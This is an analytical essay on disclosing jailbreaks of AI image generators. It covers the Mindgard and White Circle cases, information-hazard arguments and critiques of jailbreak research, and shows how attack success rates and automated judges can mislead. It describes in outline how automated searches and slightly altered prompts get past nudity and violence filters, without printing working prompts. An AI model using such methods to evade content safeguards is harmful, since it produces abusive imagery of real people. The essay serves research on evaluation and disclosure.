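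The publication date also has to hold if the developer doesn't answer. Mindgard reported another ChatGPT weakness in May and received only an automated response, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The researchers thought OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but OpenAI took more action after the BBC contacted it, roughly as Schneier would have predicted. But the BBC withheld the prompt from its story, so the pressure on OpenAI didn't depend on publishing a working attack.

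### Choosing what to withhold

Academic conferences influence this decision, and their default policies differ. In 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to discuss the ethics of their work and their compliance with its open-science policy. That policy requires authors to share code and data unless they can justify withholding them. Villa and colleagues published their study of DALL·E's filters there before OpenAI retired DALL·E 3, and they released all the code and data needed to reproduce their results.

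In 2025, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to state on a checklist whether they provided open access to their code and data, and what safeguards they had adopted for releasing material with a high risk of misuse. They could decline to provide access if they gave a reason. NeurIPS thus required authors to explain their release decisions but left those decisions to them, so two similar attacks could appear at the same conference with very different amounts of detail.

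White Circle planned to present its study of image generators at NeurIPS in November 2026, and divided its material as follows.

| Material | White Circle's plan | What it would give an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Attack software | Release | A way to repeat the study, or to look for new attacks |
| Local test system | Release | A fixed target for comparing red-teaming tools |
| Judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury | Release | A way to check what counted as a success |
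| Judging criteria for hate and suicide | Withhold | The same check, and a ready-made goal for the software |
| Discovered strategies and final prompts | Withhold | Attacks that need no further searching |
| Unsafe images | Withhold, apart from masked examples | A way to rescore the results |

The weak point is the attack software, which generated the withheld strategies and prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it three times on their local test system, and it succeeded on an average of 4.75% of prompts, with little variation between runs. Anyone who repeats this can therefore expect to find prompts that work, though perhaps not the same ones. The software uses a freely available language model with no extra training. It can work from any written definition of prohibited content, so someone seeking hate or suicide content could write their own definition to replace the withheld one.

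Releasing the software would still undo less of the withholding than this suggests. A full run against a commercial service took up to 4,000 image requests, and the researchers ran the language model on a server with four high-end processors. People with that equipment can already make nude pictures directly with an open-weight image model. Thousands of suspicious requests from one paying account should also attract the developer's attention. Withholding mainly stops people who would paste a prompt from a paper into an app, and they probably far outnumber those who would run the software. But that protection fails if one person runs the software and posts the results for everyone else.

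Kharlapenko and colleagues withheld their criteria for hate and suicide because of their greater potential for misuse. But their human reviewers agreed less about these categories than about any others. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.24 for hate and 0.34 for suicide, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity. The withheld criteria are therefore the ones that most need outside checking, which withholding them makes harder. A written definition of hateful imagery also seems less dangerous than the software that White Circle promised to release.

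Withheld details made it harder for White Circle to compare its results with earlier attack methods, several of which lacked published prompts or code. For one method, the team had to substitute 33 prompts for ten that the method's creators had never released. It rebuilt two others from their published descriptions. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they recovered each method's original performance. When an old method scores close to zero, readers can't be sure whether it never worked well, model developers have since fixed the weakness, or the reconstruction was missing something.

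Restricted access can reduce this problem. White Circle was able to use two earlier collections of explicit prompts, one limited to research with redistribution forbidden and the other shared only for academic safety research. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a team that trained a system to attack text chatbots and restricted the trained model to verified researchers. White Circle could restrict its attack software the same way, though someone would have to verify applicants, and a small company without academic connections might struggle to qualify.

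White Circle may still change its plan. Its researchers promised the release "upon publication", and Infobae reported that the company intended to do it.

### Publishing, and testing again

A disclosure should also describe what the developers knew and when. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that they "coordinate with affected vendors before publication". Press accounts suggest that White Circle coordinated more loosely. It shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, according to Infobae, which relied on reporting by Ars Technica. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* adds that the company intended to make its findings available to developers and policymakers. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions, but that doesn't show whether White Circle had warned them.

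These accounts can all be true. "Publication" might mean the November conference, which would have left White Circle time to contact people after the preprint appeared in September. But the preprint had already made public that the weaknesses existed and how the search worked, so any company that heard later got no advance warning. None of the accounts specifies which companies received the results, when, or in how much detail. The study also covered Leonardo.ai, a smaller image service that neither press account mentions. An informal message to the right engineer may well get a faster response than a web form, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a developer ignored a warning or never received one. Mindgard's three dates are more useful in that respect.

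The last step is to test again, because a developer's announcement of a fix doesn't show that the fix works. Repeating the original input shows only whether the developer has blocked that input. The finder should also try close variations to see whether the weakness remains. Harmless requests on the same subject show whether the developer has simply blocked more requests, so the finder should try those too. In the case the BBC covered, Mindgard found that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures after OpenAI had added safeguards, according to MyJoyOnline.

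Watson reports that after finishing its original tests, White Circle tried ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and found both much easier to bypass than their predecessors. If that is right, White Circle had good reason to keep its strategies private. But the report includes no success rates for the new models, so the public can't yet check the company's claim.

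## The case for keeping attack examples private

People who want to keep attack examples private even after the flaw is fixed argue that publication helps people cause harm, that most new jailbreaks teach researchers little, and that security firms profit from alarming reports. They often combine these arguments, but someone can accept one and reject the others, and only the argument about harm directly supports secrecy.

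### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The argument about harm uses terms from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something already public, which saves a person who wants to do harm from searching through countless options.

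An attack example is a data hazard. The news that a certain kind of request defeats image filters is an idea hazard, and a headline about an app that makes nude pictures is an attention hazard. By withholding Mindgard's ChatGPT prompt, the BBC avoided the data hazard but not the other two.

Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces that a jailbreak is too dangerous to publish may draw attention to it in the same way.

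Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to judge individual cases. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these applied to AI. Their main factors are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can use it, whether defenders can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread. They were writing about research that creates new abilities, such as imitating a voice, so their factors need some adapting to fit guardrails. Mindgard's prompt can be the image example. For voice, suppose that someone finds a way around a cloning service's check that a voice's owner has consented.

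Publication does less damage if attackers would have found the weakness themselves or heard about it from each other. Mindgard got its prompt by slightly altering one that people were already sharing as a joke, MyJoyOnline reports, so other users could easily have found it by accident. White Circle's prompts came from long automated searches, which few casual users would attempt. Some attackers don't need a bypass. Anyone who can run an open-weight voice model can ignore a cloning service's consent check, and 404 Media describes free video tools whose hobbyist users write guides to making sexual videos. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others have less skill and equipment.

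Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a paper does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. Chao and colleagues relied partly on this argument when they released JailbreakBench, saying that the code for most attacks was already public. Their argument is stronger than Shevlane and Dafoe's rule suggests, since a rule for future papers cannot withdraw what is already online. But a well-organised collection can still create an attention hazard by drawing attackers to material they might have overlooked.

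The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. Publication most helps attackers who could use a finding but not discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This group is very large for an image prompt, because anyone who can use a chatbot can paste it in. It is much smaller for White Circle's search software. A voice bypass is less useful on its own than an image prompt, because a fraudster also needs a recording of the person being imitated, a plausible story and a victim who believes it.

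Attackers can also learn from defensive work. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that openly released safety classifiers "can help attackers as well as defenders" because attackers can study them for weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a University of Washington model that generated fake news. When the team removed the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. This is a reason to withhold some filters as well as some attacks.

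Defenders may gain less from publication than its advocates expect. The developer of an image generator can get the prompt from a private report, and large technology companies are often the best able to find such weaknesses themselves. In the Mindgard case, OpenAI apparently lacked urgency more than information. Defenders against voice cloning, such as banks, employers and families, need to know that a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is speaking. They can learn this without seeing how to bypass a voice tool's safeguards.

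Shevlane and Dafoe treat AI differently from software mainly because of the last factor, the fix. They cite criminals who used generated speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automated detection might help, but it could require monitoring calls, use a lot of computing power and flag genuine conversations. A cloning service that learns of a bypass can repair its own consent check, but it can't protect people from voices cloned elsewhere.

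The developer of a hosted image generator can fix a bypass more easily, though the fix may not hold. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted by TechCentral.ie, calls the effort to secure these systems a "cat-and-mouse game". Other companies also have to fix the bypass in their own systems. Axios reported that Mindgard's prompt worked on Grok too, which OpenAI's filters don't protect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. For guardrails, their factors make a fairly clear case against publishing a ready-made image prompt, but a much less clear one against publishing the kind of failure, its date and its rate. They offered no measurements, only a framework, and withholding a prompt protects few people if nearly everyone who wants to make a fake nude already has a tool for it.

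The strongest reply to the harm argument is that openness has benefits besides security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left these out of their framework, but they acknowledge that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which is necessary for holding them to account. Bostrom adds that making exceptions when convenient can weaken the norm of truthful reporting. These are good reasons to publish findings, but they seldom require publishing the prompt. In the Mindgard case, BBC journalists saw how the prompt worked and looked at some of the pictures, so the public had witnesses with no commercial interest in the finding.

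### Does another jailbreak teach anything?

Javier Rando, who also led the 2022 study of Stable Diffusion's filter, questions the scientific value of jailbreak research in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay he presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. He compares this research to work on ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which researchers competed for small gains. He complains that researchers studying text models now compete for slightly higher attack success rates without explaining anything new about why guardrails fail. As evidence, he points out that researchers still test defences with one of the early automated attacks and ignore its marginally better successors.

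*Do not write that jailbreak paper* takes its model for a healthier field from the study of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and an attacker exploits the error. After a famous early paper on the attack, it says, security researchers didn't write hundreds more about further examples. The influential work that followed found fundamentally different ways to exploit the weakness, or ways to defend against it.

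Rando exempts some papers. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, the conference's site for such essays, he would still accept:

- attacks on a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, because results from systems that nobody trained to resist probably won't carry over to others;
- new types of vulnerability, because they show something about how guardrails fail that researchers didn't already know;
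- attacks on new kinds of system or new uses, because models and the ways people use them keep changing.

By this standard, an early study of a speech-to-speech assistant is probably worth a conference paper, since the assistant's guardrails have to work while it is speaking, but another rewording that gets past an old image filter isn't. White Circle's study is harder to judge. Its higher success rate from an automated search is the sort of result Rando is tired of, but the researchers tested current commercial image systems, which have several guardrails and have been studied less than chatbots.

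Rando records several objections to his essay. Some colleagues said that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees but would rather people worked on more promising problems. Others pointed out that systems are becoming more robust. He attributes most of this progress to complicated closed products with many components, and notes that people have broken all of them in some way.

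A more serious objection is that a jailbreak report can be useful without being new science. Customers and regulators want to know whether this year's product fails, and older findings may not tell them, since old prompts often stop working on new models. Rando also sees little contribution in showing that a small change defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But when Mindgard showed this with ChatGPT, the public learned that OpenAI's new safeguards were incomplete. Rando is probably right that such a result doesn't belong at a research conference, but it does belong in a published test report.

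Rando's argument supports secrecy only indirectly. If researchers learn little from one more prompt, withholding it barely hinders research, and even a modest risk of harm could justify doing so. But Rando is asking researchers to study something else, and he complains that increasingly closed systems make it harder to track progress. He objected to an undocumented filter for similar reasons in his 2022 study.

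### Do security firms gain from alarm?

Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* attacks the business behind many jailbreak reports. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. The head of security at a large company worries about jailbreaks and calls in a vendor. The vendor runs an automated red-teaming tool, shows the customer some alarming outputs and offers a guardrail that it says will stop almost all such attacks.

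Schulhoff thinks customers learn nothing from the test, because these tools find failures in every model, and that the guardrail doesn't work either. Vendors usually test guardrails on fixed lists of prompts that people wrote to attack something else. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested guardrails and other defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and found the defences far weaker than their makers had reported. He agrees with Rando that most research on attacking models is almost useless, but makes an exception for laboratories that check how badly their own models can behave.

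He overstates his case, at least for images. White Circle's own experiment showed that a strict output filter can stop an automated attack. He also has his own commercial interest, since the essay advertises his courses on red-teaming and his team's private testing services.

This criticism could apply to Mindgard, which earns its money from red-teaming. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* doesn't mention Schulhoff but concedes much of what he says about vendors. It describes companies that claim to detect 95–98% of attacks or more after testing against obvious, well-known prompts, and compares them to Volkswagen, which optimised its cars for emissions tests. Mindgard says it has yet to see a guardrail in its customer work that adaptive attacks can't bypass. It still considers guardrails a useful layer and advises buyers to hire independent testers. SecurityBrief US reports that Mindgard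 also thinks guardrails need frequent re-evaluation, which is sensible advice but would also bring the firm repeat business.

White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, says in Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) that the laboratories building these systems have a conflict of interest because they also evaluate the systems' safety, publish the results and set the standards. He wants governments to require independent evaluations. Such a rule could bring firms like his more work, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. His colleague Dmitrii Kharlapenko adds that the field has no agreed minimum standards for testing image generators. Without them, firms seeking alarming figures and developers seeking reassuring ones have considerable freedom in choosing their tests.

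A firm's commercial motive is a reason to check its findings, and secrecy makes it easier for the firm to exaggerate them. This concern conflicts with the concern that publishing attack examples could cause harm. The way to address both concerns is to show the examples privately to someone who has no stake in the result.

### Who would see the examples instead?

Developers could share attack examples privately with each other. In the Mindgard case, a warning from OpenAI might have let Grok's developer prepare, if the companies trusted each other with evidence of their failures. But the public would not learn which products had failed, who knew or how long they took to act, and the companies would all have an interest in saying nothing. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist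 on secrecy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, made a similar point about OpenAI's text guardrails, saying that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". Developers could keep the public better informed by publishing the number of reports they receive, the kinds of content involved and the dates of their fixes, without publishing any prompts.

Government institutes could hold the examples and run the tests themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes sexual images of children, wants developers to test image generators thoroughly for such misuse before release, according to Watson. A public institute does not sell guardrails and could repeat the same test on competing products. The law would still limit its work, because many countries prohibit making some of this content even for a test. How much accountability is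 lost depends on the terms of access. If testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse, choose which version the institute sees or make confidentiality a condition. The public then has to trust the institute as well as the company. Legally requiring developers to submit to tests and the institute to publish failure rates would remove much of this problem, though the institute might still be reluctant to embarrass a company that its government wants to attract.

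Researchers could also keep attack examples in restricted datasets and vet the people who apply to use them. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Grover's developers did a loose version of this in 2019. They published the code, gave the larger trained models to researchers who emailed them, and released those models to everyone several months later. White Circle's use of two restricted prompt collections suggests that outsiders can do useful work with this kind of access. One drawback is that whoever controls the dataset chooses who may check the findings, and university researchers usually qualify more easily than journalists, campaign groups or small companies. Another is that one careless recipient can make the whole collection public.

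Vetted access probably reduces accountability the least, as long as the developer doesn't decide who gets access. Several independent groups can examine the same prompts and outputs, disagree in public about what they show, and expose a firm that has inflated its success rate. Private sharing among developers allows none of this, so it works better as an early warning than as a substitute for disclosure.

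## Do published success rates measure real failures of image generators?

In April 2026, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* reported attack success rates of up to 74.47%. In September, the White Circle team (Kharlapenko and colleagues) reported much lower rates for nudity: about 13% on DALL·E 3, 9% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. They also wrote that earlier attacks with reported rates of about 30% on DALL·E 3 now barely worked. The two groups counted different things and used different judges, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

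### What the rate counts

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers count as an attempt. They often request several pictures for each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them breaks the rules. If N is the number of prompts, k is the number of pictures per prompt, and t is the score at which a judge calls a picture a violation, then:

ASR per prompt = (prompts with at least one of k pictures scoring t or more) ÷ N

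A researcher who counts pictures instead uses:

ASR per picture = (pictures scoring t or more) ÷ (N × k)

Suppose 100 prompts produce 300 pictures, and ten of the prompts produce one violating picture each. The rate is 10% per prompt but 3.3% per picture. Kharlapenko and colleagues calculated the rate per prompt, with three pictures for each and a threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The April study's highest rate was measured with up to four pictures per prompt.

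Allowing more tries per request can greatly raise a jailbreak's success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks for text models, in which one scored 89% with 392 tries per request and the other scored 31% with one try. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which jailbreak is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model, though it used a different judge.

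The choice of requests matters as much. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Some of these requests weren't harmful, such as one asking how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers such questions may be behaving properly, but the earlier study counted each answer as a safety failure.

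### How well automated judges recognise a violation

A study can produce thousands of pictures, so researchers usually let software decide which ones break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its mistakes:

expected ASR = (recall × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The better a generator's guardrails, the more its measured success rate depends on the judge's false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose that 1% of a generator's pictures are real violations, and that a judge catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless pictures. The measured rate will be about 5.8%, nearly six times the true rate, and 86% of the flagged pictures will be harmless. The same judge's false alarms would have little effect on the measured rate in a study of an unguarded model, where most pictures might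 be violations.

To measure such mistakes, Kharlapenko and colleagues themselves sorted about 1,300 pictures from several image generators into three groups: no violation or a weak one, borderline, and explicit. They counted only explicit pictures as successes. Where they collected repeated labels, three or four people judged each picture independently. Agreement was only moderate for nudity (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect) and weaker for the other categories, so people often disagreed about which pictures should count.

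The team compared these labels with the verdicts of automated judges. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector that earlier studies often used. CLIP-NSFW and Q16 are other image classifiers, and InternVL2 is a general model that can interpret pictures. White Circle preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and gave it a written definition of each violation. The table shows precision first and recall second.

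| Judge, nudity only | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% | 33% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% | 63% / 57% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |
| Explicit pictures in the sample | 53 of 189 | 22 of 87 | 21 of 64 |

NudeNet missed most violations, while InternVL2 found most of them but also flagged many harmless pictures. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. For example, NudeNet's 17% precision on Nano Banana 2 seems to come from one correct flag out of six. But the general pattern is clear enough, and others besides White Circle have found it.

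*UnsafeBench* (2024) reported that NudeNet and several other classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. NudeNet's developers had trained it on real photographs, which may explain the difference. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe, with an agreement of 0.786 on a similar scale. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which Rando and colleagues had reverse-engineered in 2022, matched their final labels on only 59.0% of the pictures. Two other classifiers matched them on 73.5% and 89.2%, and the researchers chose the one with the higher rate. But a high agreement rate can mislead when violations are rare. If only 5% of pictures are violations, a classifier that never flags anything will still match the human labels 95% of the time.

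A better judge still needs a threshold. On 582 pictures with human labels, Gemini had 70% precision and 84% recall at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, its precision rose to 95% but its recall fell to 39%. Researchers could substantially change the rate they publish for the same pictures by moving the threshold by 0.1.

### Rescoring the earlier attacks

White Circle reran several earlier attack methods and checked the results with its own judge. A paper presented at NeurIPS in 2025 had reported a 31.33% success rate for its method on DALL·E 3. In White Circle's rerun of that method, NudeNet flagged a success on 17 of 33 prompts (52%), while Gemini flagged only three of the 990 requested images (0.3%) as violating.

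Comparing 52% with 0.3% exaggerates the judge's effect, because 52% is a share of prompts and 0.3% is a share of pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so Gemini's rate per prompt must have been between 3% and 9%. That is still more than four-fifths lower than 52% on the same pictures, and only the judge can explain the difference.

Two-thirds of NudeNet's flags on DALL·E 3 were correct in the table above, but it failed badly here, probably because the attack software used NudeNet's results to determine which attempts worked. Software rewarded for triggering a detector tends to find pictures that the detector wrongly flags, so the detector's precision on an ordinary sample no longer applies.

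The highest earlier success rate that Kharlapenko and colleagues mention for DALL·E 3 is 85.71%, from one of the methods that White Circle had to rebuild. On a local test system, the rebuilt version's success rate on the same 75 prompts fell from 73.3% under the local judge to 6.7% under Gemini. Because the prompts were the same, this comparison shows more clearly how much a weak judge can inflate a success rate. But White Circle doesn't report running this method on DALL·E 3, so the 85.71% remains unchecked.

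Three other methods scored zero on DALL·E 3 even with their own judges, so the change of judge doesn't explain the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues had reproduced all three on older open-weight models to within four percentage points of the published rates, so their versions were not simply broken. OpenAI may have patched the weaknesses after the original studies, or the methods may never have transferred well to DALL·E 3. For two of the three, the team also had to replace a text model that now refuses to help.

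White Circle's audit is good evidence that these attacks no longer work well, but weaker evidence that the original reports were wrong, because an attack that failed in 2026 could have worked in 2024. The paper nevertheless attributes the high rates in recent studies mainly to bad judges and to attacks that depended on a few human-written prompts. For DALL·E 3, its direct evidence against the judges comes largely from one rerun with 33 substitute prompts.

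### White Circle's own rates

Kharlapenko and colleagues then reported how often their own software obtained nude pictures. They gave one rate based on Gemini's verdicts and another that counted only violations that a person confirmed. The last column is an estimate, explained below, based on the human-reviewed rate.

| System | Gemini, per prompt | After human review, per prompt | Flagged prompts confirmed | Estimated rate per picture |
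|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 55% | 4.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 60% | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2, default filter | 5.06% | 3.27% | 65% | 1.1% |

Human review removed between a third and nearly half of the apparent successes, even though White Circle had itself chosen and tuned the judge. The review may also have missed some real violations, since the paper suggests that people checked only the pictures Gemini had flagged. In the labelled sample, Gemini missed about 30% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3 but only 9% of those from Nano Banana 2, so the gap between the two systems could be wider than the reviewed rates suggest.

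These rates come from the final stage of testing, in which the team used only the approaches that had worked best earlier. In the previous stage, the human-reviewed rates were 5.16% for DALL·E 3, 5.72% for Nano Banana 2 and 1.52% for GPT-Image-2. So the 13.33% is the success rate on DALL·E 3 of the attacks White Circle had already found to work best. Leonardo.ai, which the team tested only in the earlier stage, had a human-reviewed rate of 40.1%, so the choice of system can matter far more than any of these refinements.

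The ranking also depends on the type of content, so a company could probably find a category that supports advertising its system as the safest. DALL·E 3 did worst of the three systems in the table on nudity but best on self-injury, with a rate of 0.9% compared with 11.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 47.0% for Nano Banana 2. On hateful images, DALL·E 3 again did worst at 32.9%, followed by GPT-Image-2 at 31.0% and Nano Banana 2 at 21.3%.

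Most of the figures for these other categories are estimates, because reviewing every flagged picture would have taken too long. The team multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample. For hate on DALL·E 3, for example, 69.9% multiplied by 0.47 gives 32.9%. For nudity, where reviewed rates are available, the same method would have given 16.4% for DALL·E 3, 8.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 3.4% for GPT-Image-2, compared with reviewed rates of 13.3%, 9.5% and 3.3%. That is close enough for rough estimates, at least for nudity. The estimates for hate and suicide on the two newer systems are less reliable, since a single annotator labelled those samples.

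### What a rate of 13.33% means for one picture

The 13.33% for DALL·E 3 is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit picture in three tries. To estimate the rate for a single picture, assume that every try has the same chance of success, q, and that the tries are independent. The chance that all three fail is (1 − q)³, so:

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.1333

This gives q = 0.047, or about 4.7% per picture. Under the same assumptions, the success rate would be 38% with ten tries per prompt and 76% with thirty. A researcher could truthfully publish any of these figures for the same guardrails.

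Real prompts don't have equal odds of success, because some almost always fail and others work repeatedly. The true rate per picture must lie between 4.4%, if each successful prompt produced exactly one explicit picture, and 13.33%, if each produced three, so 4.7% is near the bottom of the range. White Circle's rerun of the method from the 85.71% study suggests that successes cluster on certain prompts. Its 6.7% rate per prompt appears to come from five tries each, which would mean about 1.4% per picture if the tries were independent, but the actual rate was 2.9%.

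The conversion also allows a fairer comparison between White Circle's software and the method presented at NeurIPS. When White Circle ran that method with Gemini instead of NudeNet as its guide, Gemini judged 1.7% of the DALL·E 3 pictures to be violations. White Circle's software scored 24.44% with the same judge, or roughly 8.9% per picture. That is about five times the older method's rate, a real improvement but far smaller than the roughly 44-fold difference between 13.33% and 0.3%.

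The 13.33% and 4.7% rates describe prompts that software wrote to get nudity past the filters. Almost nobody making a birthday card writes anything similar, so neither rate is the chance that an ordinary user will come across nudity. Multiplying 4.7% by the billions of pictures that people make each week would therefore produce a meaningless total. Estimating that chance would require a random sample of real requests, which usually only the developer has.

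The rates don't measure a determined abuser's chance of success either. Someone with one working prompt can reuse it and will probably succeed on much more than 4.7% of pictures, while someone improvising without White Circle's software might succeed much less often.

### How far to trust the audit

White Circle has a commercial interest in its preprint, which makes its own tool look better than its competitors'. The annotators belonged to the author team, and the paper doesn't report whether they knew which method had produced each picture. An annotator who expected a rival method to fail might have labelled a doubtful picture borderline instead of explicit, which would have counted as a failure. Kharlapenko and colleagues could have settled this by having outsiders label a few hundred pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

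The same team also wrote the definitions that Gemini used, revised them after looking at its mistakes in pilot runs, and then kept them unchanged for the comparison. It then supplied the labels used to measure Gemini's accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a study of judges for text models, warns that a judge and a labelled dataset from the same team may share assumptions about what counts as a success. Its researchers therefore gave more weight to results that held across two datasets from different teams. White Circle's annotators worked without detailed rules or examples, so they were less likely to have just repeated Gemini's definitions, but the lack of guidance may also be one reason they disagreed so often.

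The sampling probably inflates Gemini's recall as well. The team used Gemini's own scores to select the main set of nudity pictures and deliberately included extra high-scoring ones, so the set contains fewer of the violations Gemini missed than a random sample would. The paper's introduction puts the recall of NudeNet, another judge, at 4–8% on well-guarded systems, but the tables include values of 12% and 24%.

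However, the team did check whether Gemini was an unusual judge. Six other models' judgments matched Gemini's on 75–84% of the 582 labelled pictures, compared with roughly half expected by chance. The team also published the human-reviewed rates beside the higher automated ones, which suggests the company was not interested only in a large number.

Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margin of error for their main nudity rates. The final stage allowed 1,500 picture requests per system, enough for at most 500 prompts. With 500 independent prompts, the 95% range would be about 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3 and 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the prompts resembled each other, but the difference between the two systems is too big to be due to sampling chance.

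Outsiders can no longer repeat the DALL·E 3 tests, because OpenAI removed the model from its developer service four months before White Circle published, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models. OpenAI has since removed it from ChatGPT too, according to Notebookcheck. In November, OpenAI announced that it will also retire GPT-Image-2 on 10 February 2027. White Circle's local test system won't let anyone check the rates on commercial products, even once it is released.

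### The 74.47% from April 2026

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* reports its highest success rate for an old version of Stable Diffusion, which it places among models with minimal external safeguards. The study tested five simple types of attack, requesting four pictures per prompt, and used three automated checkers to determine success. The most successful type reached 74.47% according to Q16, the classifier that White Circle found to have 27% precision for nudity on DALL·E 3. Q16 may be more precise on Stable Diffusion, where real violations are more common, but the study doesn't report how well Q16's verdicts match human ones.

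It does report a single-picture rate of 54.95% for the same attack and checker. If each try had been independent with equal odds, four tries would have raised this to about 96%, but the actual rate was 74.47%. The 4.7% estimate relies on the same assumption, which can be misleading when some prompts work nearly every time and others almost never.

The success rate also depended heavily on the checker. For another of the five types of attack, the three checkers gave rates of 57.58%, 43.38% and 35.62%. The study reports their average as 35.54%, but the correct figure is 45.53%. Its averages for the other four types are also too low, by smaller amounts. These look like honest mistakes, since they make the attacks seem less effective, but they suggest that nobody checked the table carefully.

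The results for commercial systems are nearly as high, ranging from 49.33% to 74.00% across Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, but they are harder to interpret. The researchers report 150 attempts per test but don't specify whether an attempt was a picture or a prompt with several tries. They mention "existing safety checkers and qualitative inspection" without explaining who or what judged these particular pictures. Grok appears in the results but not in the list of systems tested, and the researchers don't specify the versions of the commercial products.

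Four of the 20 commercial rates cannot come from 150 attempts. A rate of 63.00%, for example, would require 94.5 successes. The other three would also require a number of successes ending in .5, which would make sense if the researchers had made 300 attempts or averaged two people's verdicts. Either explanation is harmless, but the researchers should have explained the discrepancy.

The April study and White Circle's audit don't really contradict each other. White Circle counted only explicit nudity in its main comparison and had people confirm it. The April study covered restricted or unsafe content more broadly, including violence, and its researchers describe one of their example prompts as partially benign. The April study's figures support the claim that simple requests can get questionable pictures from commercial systems, but they are poor evidence that such requests produce seriously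 prohibited pictures in half to three-quarters of cases.

### Reading a reported rate

A reader can start by restating the percentage as a count. A good report gives enough detail to do this in a sentence such as "on 3 March, 40 of 400 prompts written to obtain nudity produced at least one explicit picture in three tries from this version at its default filter setting." Without that detail, the percentage can't be compared with any other.

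A study should also report how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries. If 35 of those 400 requests work without any attack, the attack has added very little, and the finding mostly shows that a guardrail is missing. The April study's results don't include this baseline. A study should also include a few of its prompts, or at least a clear description of the prohibited content, to show that a successful picture would break the developer's published rules.

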